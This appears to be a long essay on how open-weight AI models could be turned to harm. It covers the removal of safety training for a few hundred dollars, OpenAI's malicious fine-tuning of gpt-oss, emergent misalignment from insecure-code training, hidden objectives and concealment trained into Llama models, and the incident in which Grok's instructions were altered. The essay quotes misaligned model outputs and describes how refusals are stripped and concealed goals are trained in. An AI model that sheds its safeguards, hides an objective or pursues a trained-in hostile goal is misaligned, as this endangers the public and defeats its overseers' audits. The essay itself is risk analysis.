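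The lag also gives little protection during the patch gap, the days between publishing a fix and delivering it. GLM-5.3 will still be able to read security fixes that Mozilla writes next year for flaws nobody knows about today. Months of preparation can reduce the number of flaws, but defenders have only those few days to deal with the ones that remain. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Browser makers can do both, but hospitals take longer to update their machines.

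In June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Open-weight models also help defenders, including some whom closed models refuse to help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. American models refused to help investigate because of their safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

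Nobody has settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found nine arguments in the literature favoring attackers and nine favoring defenders, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had underrated these models' risks. But he also took the reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous because defenders with better tools also find more flaws.

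A willing builder could succeed even if attackers didn't have the advantage overall, as long as breaking into a few badly protected targets did enough damage. But none of these tests shows that an open-weight model could kill large numbers of people by hacking. Reading files through a browser or taking over a small firm's network falls far short of that, and the institutes gave K3 its initial access to a network that nobody was defending.

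The absolute level of capability probably matters even more in biology, but AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't show how much the model knows.

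### Who decides what gets published

In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models. The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed models but so far not open-weight ones. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them afterwards. In August, Axios wrote that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. China also has AI rules, but Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

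The decision has therefore been largely up to the developers. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it assessed the risks and strengthened the model's safeguards. Only selected partners would have access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai published the weights later that month.

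Z.ai had also promised to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It can do this on its own service, where it screens requests and monitors the model's work, but it conceded that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published weights. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's training to refuse, which anyone with the weights can remove. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

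A two-week delay is less than a tenth of a lag of six or seven months. It might give a few partners time to fix urgent flaws, but it would make almost no difference to a hospital. A longer delay would have helped more, but only until a competitor published an equally good model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Ament and colleagues thought from its early test results that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, even though Moonshot had left cyberattack material out of its training. If they were right, never releasing GLM-5.3's weights would have given defenders only about ten more weeks.

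## Llama 2 and gpt-oss: what fine-tuning a released model removes and adds

Researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that a small group can cheaply fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. The common worry that fine-tuning gives bad actors near-frontier capability for very little money also assumes that the group can make the model better at something dangerous, which needs separate evidence. In 2025 OpenAI used its best training methods to try to make its own model, gpt-oss, better at dangerous tasks. It got some improvement in biology and almost none in hacking.

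### Under $200 for Llama 2

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it was the most capable open-weight model, and Meta had invested heavily in training the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid that training with one chip and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The largest version, which has 70 billion weights, refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before their fine-tuning and five after it. On another set of 520 requests, the fine-tuned model also refused five, about 1%.

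The fine-tuned model also stopped refusing most requests that involved breaking copyright, although none of the fine-tuning examples covered copyright. This suggests that refusing is a fairly general behavior, which a builder can remove without anticipating every topic.

Lermen and colleagues found no sign that the model had become less capable. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, went from 62% to 63%, and its score on a test of common sense went from 82% to 83%. These changes are too small to mean much, and two tests could easily miss some damage. But the scores are what one would expect if the fine-tuning had changed which requests the model refused and left its knowledge intact.

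*Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 for even less money, under $2.50. Anyone who does this can save the change as a file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies of the model without repeating the work.

### Stripping the largest models

Nobody seems to have published what it costs to strip the safeguards from a model as large as Kimi K3. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, that stripping gets harder as models get bigger. He adds that people have still stripped large open-weight models within days of their release.

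The chips probably wouldn't cost much by the standards of a group like Aum Shinrikyo. If the job took 64 chips for three days (an invented figure), it would cost about $9,200 at the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour. The group would also need someone who could run a training job across that many chips, and fewer people can do that than can fine-tune a model on one chip.

Larger models' refusals aren't reliably harder to remove. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) groups 24 open models by how easily their refusals can be removed. Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, is in the most susceptible group, while two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the 24-billion-weight Mistral-Small, are in the resistant group.

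Stripping a large model of its refusals can make it less capable, though how much seems to depend on who does it. Hadley warns that at frontier scale the results are uncertain and performance often suffers. But OpenAI's researchers cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero and kept its scores on general tests, with only mild adjustments to the training settings. They know their own model unusually well, and it is less than a twentieth the size of K3. An amateur stripping K3 might lose more of its capability. Even a loss too small for a short test to detect could matter to a willing builder whose agent has to carry a plan through hundreds of steps.

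Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to fine-tune one themselves, because others have already uploaded one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These modified copies are on the same public sites as the originals and are just as easy to download.

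Developers can't do much about these copies. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

In July 2026 Hadley wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how K3 would behave after someone tried to remove its refusals, though he thought a competent team could find out in a few weeks. He also wanted developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results, and said he knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. He overlooked gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had published roughly this kind of test a year earlier. I expect K3's refusals can be removed too, given what happened to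 K2, but that is a guess from a related model.

### What stripped models agree to do

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark measures how readily models help with terrorism. For its first run, the organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The run covered 26 of the 152 terrorist uses of AI that the organisation had listed. The testers asked each question once, in text, and did not press a model that refused. They varied the stated reason for asking, from academic research to an open wish to cause harm.

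Third parties had stripped two of the models of their safeguards and posted them on well-known download sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

Ordinary models were far from safe. When the testers claimed to be researchers, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, so a would-be terrorist could get part of the benefit of removing a model's safeguards by lying to it. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but they complied with about two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Someone who wanted an AI to pursue a murderous goal would probably need help with planning more than information about explosives.

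Two stripped models are a very small sample. Hadley doesn't give their sizes or say how often the originals complied, so the figures don't show how much difference the stripping made. Compliance also doesn't show competence, since a small stripped model might agree to everything and know very little. Hadley points out that confident but nonsensical answers wouldn't help a terrorist.

The benchmark therefore also graded whether answers gave a person more than they could have found with ordinary web searches. About a third of the answers did. Nine of the 27 models produced accurate, usable instructions, including some for making explosives.

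### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned the model themselves, as would an attacker who had technical experts, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on compute, but who could not train a similar model from scratch.

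OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to train it separately for biology and for hacking. The biology training used expert questions and problems, some of them private to OpenAI, and taught the model to search the web for answers. The hacking training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed software.

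They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, one of the best closed models of the time, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology model improved a lot on some tests. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a web browser. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that weakness.

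It also did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat o3 by one point on the fourth. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a web browser.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks it scored zero without hints, as did o3. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on approaches that might have worked.

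Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but somebody would probably notice them on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. METR (2025), an outside group, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

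### OpenAI's resources and a cult's

A compute budget of $1 million is 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2. Aum Shinrikyo had that much money, but money alone wouldn't have bought OpenAI's training software, its private biology data or the people who knew how to use them. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Their study therefore likely overstates what most groups could achieve by fine-tuning.

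An attacker would have some advantages over OpenAI, mainly time. OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model, but someone who has downloaded it can keep working on it for years and use better methods as other people publish them. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed some of the model's potential, because their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

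### A year later

OpenAI's reasons for thinking gpt-oss safe to release don't apply to the open-weight models of 2026. Part of its case was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. That was reasonable for one release, but a series of such releases can add a great deal. Wallace and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect and say that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

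When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, in July 2025, it was already treating the model as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they would have reached the same general ability between November 2025 and May 2026. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, and no published study seems to have applied malicious fine-tuning to K3 or GLM-5.3. But a test of gpt-oss offers little reassurance when K3 scores close to Claude Fable 5 on popular benchmarks.

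Post-training can evidently add a dangerous ability, despite the finding that extra training added little hacking ability. By Z.ai's own figures, post-training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Several things could explain why OpenAI's attempt did so much worse. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the easy gains may have been gone. The training challenges included no real, previously unknown software flaws. GLM-5.2 may also have been a better model to start from.

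Z.ai is also a company with a large research budget, so its success doesn't show that a cult or a terrorist group could do the same. The price of a real improvement in hacking must lie somewhere between Lermen's $200 and Z.ai's budget, but nobody has published a good estimate of it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, a developer might prefer to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They removed training documents that contained terms connected with biological threats. In one version, a small AI classifier checked some of these documents and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, with no measurable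 harm to the models' other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Safeguards that other researchers had added after pre-training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

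This is impressive compared with earlier methods, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

They think good training data would be harder to get than compute. The data and tests they used, which cover fairly harmless topics related to biological threats, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Aum could have paid that, but it would have needed experts to write the material, and a group with such experts could ask them for advice directly.

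Filtering fails more clearly when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could readily use a passage that contained the answer. A builder can supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine, which also helped gpt-oss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the person could have found it without the model. That is partly true, but a model can also read far more than a person and help apply what it finds.

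Filtering worked better when combined with *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Models with both defences often couldn't use the answer even when a supplied passage contained it. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated all of the defences.

It's also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. O'Brien's models were small and weren't trained as chatbots, and most of the tests were multiple choice. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model. Casper and colleagues suggest the result may depend on the details of the filtering.

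Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Leaving hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test, but The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

### A model can lack knowledge and still have a bad goal

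Filtering also does little to control what a model is inclined to do. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a developer can keep a model from learning precise scientific facts because those facts come from few documents. Being hostile or obedient doesn't require such facts, and a model can pick up these tendencies from almost anywhere.

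A model without knowledge of virology could therefore still take on the goal of killing people through its instructions or further training. It would be worse at using a virus to do so, but it could look up the missing information or choose another method, such as hacking, that its developer hadn't filtered out.

Cheap fine-tuning can remove a released model's refusals and leave a willing builder with the abilities the model already has. In 2023 that model was Llama 2, and Lermen and colleagues thought models of that time could do only limited harm. A group that managed to remove the refusals from K3.1 Pro today would have a far more capable model, because Moonshot has already paid for the improvement.

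## The insecure-code and hidden-objective experiments: models trained to have bad goals

A model stripped of its refusals answers whatever its user asks, but it doesn't have a deviant goal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. The model scored 7% on a test for malicious or unethical answers because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable people, but it wasn't generally hostile. It became so after OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it on several thousand pieces of bad advice.

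A builder who wants a dangerous goal in a model's weights has to train it in after removing the model's refusals. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this training takes few resources. But most of them tested how models answer questions, which is weak evidence of how the models would behave over weeks of work.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples were about violence or power, yet when the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

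*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in two control experiments, when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code or on insecure code that they presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The effect seems to have depended on the model giving flawed code to somebody who hadn't asked for it.

The hostile answers were a minority. GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the fairer one. A plan needs more consistency than that. If five steps each depended on a hostile disposition that appeared 20% of the time, the whole plan would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. (This assumes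 that the steps are independent, which is too pessimistic from the builder's point of view, since a model that has begun a hostile plan will often continue it.)

The training costs very little. If each example had 500 tokens (an assumed figure), one pass through all 6,000 examples on a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about $3 of computing at the rates used earlier. In practice the builder would have to rent enough chips to hold the model, but 64 chips for three hours would cost less than $400.

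### Which models it works on

Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two results.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but the only open-weight models that did so in both training runs were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

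Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. If that trend continues, Kimi K3 would be more susceptible than DeepSeek-V3.1, since it has four times as many weights, but nobody seems to have published the experiment on a model that large.

Someone who wanted to build a model with bad goals wouldn't have to use insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance, and every dataset had a stronger effect than the insecure code. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

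Training on such data can misalign small models too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained coherent 99% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. Their test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training, so this result is less surprising.

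Schreiber and Goldstein mean their paper to be reassuring. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before they became misaligned in other ways, so a careful developer could stop training before that point. Wang and colleagues found the effect easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

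Both findings help developers who want to avoid the effect, but a builder who wants it can keep training and never apply the cure. Pre-training the model on better text doesn't seem to help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model pre-trained on extra text about well-behaved AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

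### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues investigated why training a model on bad advice about cars could lead it to suggest bank robbery. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

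One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Bad advice is more typical of a villain than of a helpful assistant, so training on it would strengthen the villain character and bring out its other behaviour too. Reinforcement learning produced a similar result, even though the model saw no bad examples and only received higher scores for wrong answers. One model trained this way described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

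In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the talk of personas is misleading. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Answers were more hostile when the question was closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and hostility. A model that had adopted a villainous persona should be hostile on every question. They also found that rewriting the same training material in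 another format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

A third possibility is that the training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than shifting it towards a villainous one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes to distinguish these two explanations by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to answer questionnaires in different characters.

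If Li and colleagues are right that hostility fades as tasks become less like the training examples, the builder's job would be a bit harder, because the examples would need to resemble the work the model will do. Another model can write this more varied data.

### Anthropic's hidden objective

Training a model on insecure code gives it a nasty disposition by accident. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who had a frontier developer's resources, deliberately gave a model a particular flawed objective so that other researchers could practise finding it.

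The hidden objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, even where the graders are wrong. Marks and colleagues made up 52 biases for these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and answers that recommend films or remind people to vote.

According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents that described all 52 biases. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit most of the biases and hide this. They left a few biases out of this second stage, so the model knew about them only from the documents.

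Sheshadri and colleagues did much the same to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with simpler methods. It learned to exploit the left-out biases as well. This is the best evidence so far that training can give a model something like a goal, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes doesn't explain why a model would exploit a different bias it wasn't trained to exploit. A general aim of pleasing the graders would explain it, but so might a cruder tendency to do whatever the documents describe AI models as doing, and the two would look the same in this test.

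When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only on good examples of the behaviour, it did not generalise well to the biases left out of training. It did generalise well when they trained it to prefer whichever of two answers exploited more biases. A willing builder who used the simplest kind of fine-tuning might therefore produce a model that had learned a set of habits, and wrongly believe it had learned a goal.

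Four teams of researchers tried to work out what Marks and colleagues had trained into the original model, and three succeeded. Making the model write about the assistant in the third person revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, and making it write the user's side of the conversation did so in 1.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that neither method worked on their version after they trained it to conceal its objective.

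AI systems have since attempted the same search. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. The most useful tools were for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had also used this model while developing them.

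### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training in *AuditBench* to make 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flattered the user, and others had a "secret loyalty", slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

One of their recipes used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so that the model would otherwise act normally. A version of Claude without the usual refusals produced the first set after being told to play a model with that behaviour. A willing builder could instead use an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

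These models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Such admissions would help a willing builder, who has to check whether a goal has taken hold and has little need to hide it. An AI investigator found the behaviour only 22% of the time on average in the hardest models to investigate, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment.

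Concealment would matter more to a builder who wanted other people to run the model. A stripped model with a hidden loyalty wouldn't stand out among all the others on public download sites. People who have the original model can check for this by comparing the two, but few who download a model will. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) looked at which words became more likely after fine-tuning, and a single pass gave clues to about a third of the 52 biases.

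### From answers to actions

A model can add chocolate to a recipe in a single answer, but pursuing a deviant goal such as mass killing would require it to make a plan, keep to it for a long time, and try something else when a step failed. None of the experiments so far tested for this, and some evidence suggests that training can change a model's answers while leaving its actions largely unchanged.

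In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, to follow a constitution of five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on a test, prefer America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The training seemed to work. The model almost always chose the right cheese and the American company, and one version explained its choices by referring to American interests.

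The rules had less influence on longer tasks. The trained models cheated less than the original model on short written exercises, but about as often on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. In a simulation where models could take harmful actions, two of the three trained versions did so somewhat more often than the original, despite the rule against harm. Training a model on bad rules may likewise change its answers more than its actions. A builder could train the model on long tasks instead, but that is more work than collecting 6,000 question-and-answer pairs.

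Khursheed and colleagues also tested how well the character survived later training against it. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. After 120 steps, the two rates barely differed. The preference for America often weakened as well.

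This kind of fragility would matter to a developer who trains a model in several stages. It matters less to someone who wants the model to have a dangerous goal, because they can stop training once the model has learned it, and the weights won't change after that.

The training didn't seem to reduce capability much. Scores on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction-following fell after the first stage, then recovered to near their original level. That is encouraging for someone trying to build such a model, but it comes from two short tests on a small model. Too much training can also damage a model. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, the models became less coherent as they became more misaligned.

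### Holding a goal over a long task

Research on long tasks mostly concerns goals that agents receive as instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens and found that all of them drifted from their goal to some extent, especially when the task required them to adapt and something in it pushed them towards a different goal.

Agents have since become better at keeping to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models running an invented hedge fund kept trying to maximise its profits even under pressure to do something else. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. The paper also notes that an agent that can't keep to a goal for long can't carry out a long deception either, so a fault that developers want to fix has been providing some protection.

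Even these tests are short compared with how long a willing builder might want an agent to pursue its goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two proposed ways of keeping an agent to its objective, and notes that the literature it cites has no benchmark that tests whether either works over hours or days.

A test for trained goals wouldn't be hard to design. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated mailbox, with eight tools and the option to refuse. The prompt gives the agent a goal, and the messages contain facts from which it can work out that only a harmful action will preserve that goal. Running longer versions of these scenarios on models with a fine-tuned goal would be better evidence of what people willing to build dangerous AI could achieve than another set of hostile answers.

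### Would an instruction do just as well?

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning four ordinary open-weight models on insecure code with simply telling them to be evil. They scored the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). The fine-tuned models averaged 28. Without the fine-tuning, the same models averaged 50 when told to act evil in a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Better training data would probably narrow the gap, but removing the models' refusals, which the experiment didn't do, would probably raise the score from prompting.

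A builder can also use an instruction to give a model a specific target. When the model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank, it was giving its user bad advice rather than working towards a goal. It would presumably also give bad advice to a builder who asked how to grow a pathogen. Someone planning a mass killing needs competent, truthful help, so an obedient stripped model instructed to kill may be more useful to them than a generally malicious one.

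A model that is instructed to pursue a goal may drift from it over time, but agent software can repeat the goal at every step, as Auto-GPT did. Training the goal into the model has the advantage when the builder won't be there to give the instruction, such as when other people are running the model, or when somebody might delete or override the instruction.

### Cheap goals or shallow personas

These experiments can be read as practical support for the orthogonality thesis. Researchers trained finished models to prefer certain cheeses, be loyal to Russia or favor violence. They usually used a few thousand examples and did not report a large loss of ability. On this reading, capability is the expensive part of an AI system, and anyone who has a capable model can change its goal for a few hundred dollars.

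The other reading is that the training only taught the model to play a part, and not very thoroughly, without changing its goals. About 120 examples were enough to undo the insecure-code training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that the misalignment occupied only a very small part of the space of a model's possible internal states, however much of the model the fine-tuning could alter. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona in GPT-4o, the model sounded like a comically evil character. If a model is imitating fictional villains, it may also imitate their plans, which tend to fail.

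The evidence fits the second reading better for insecure code, and the first somewhat better for Anthropic's hidden objective, where the behaviour spread to biases that the training had left out. If "shallow" means easy to reverse, the helpful assistant is shallow too, as the cheap removal of Llama 2's refusals showed, yet companies still rely on it for long and difficult jobs. Shallowness would be a real obstacle for a willing builder if it meant that the model would abandon the goal partway through a long plan, but the tests of trained goals have been too short to show that.

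The obstacle would also have to apply to goals given by instruction, because a builder who can't train a lasting goal into a model can still put one in its instructions. Agents in 2026 keep to an instructed goal better than those of 2025 did, at least when the goal is to make money for a hedge fund. A model with its refusals removed would have to do the same with a goal that its original training discouraged, and some effects of that training may remain.

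## Grok's altered instructions: willing people inside the frontier developers

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI changed the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. For several hours afterwards, Grok answered questions about baseball, taxes and a dog show by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The chatbot ran on Grok 3, one of the largest models trained by then. The employee only had to edit some text to control it, while an outsider would have had to steal the model or wait months for a downloadable one as good.

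A frontier developer consists of employees, executives and owners, and a government may be able to give all of them orders. If any of them wanted to give an AI a deviant goal, they would start with one of the best models in existence. Those who argue that dangerous people lack the means tend to treat a developer instead as a single actor that wants customers and obeys the law.

### What happened to Grok

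xAI explained the May incident late the next day. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the company blamed an employee whose edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Somebody had got round its code review. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received an answer about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had scripted the answer and then made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

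The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) questioned whether the edit was really one employee's idea, because Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has repeatedly promoted the claim of a white genocide. A South African court and outside experts reject that claim. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "thought it would help", and said Musk was not involved.

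After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok posted praise of Hitler.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update accidentally restored some old instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", described with approval how he would round people up and send them to camps, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze the account on the evening of 8 July and turned it back on that Saturday, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic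 Grok social media posts*.

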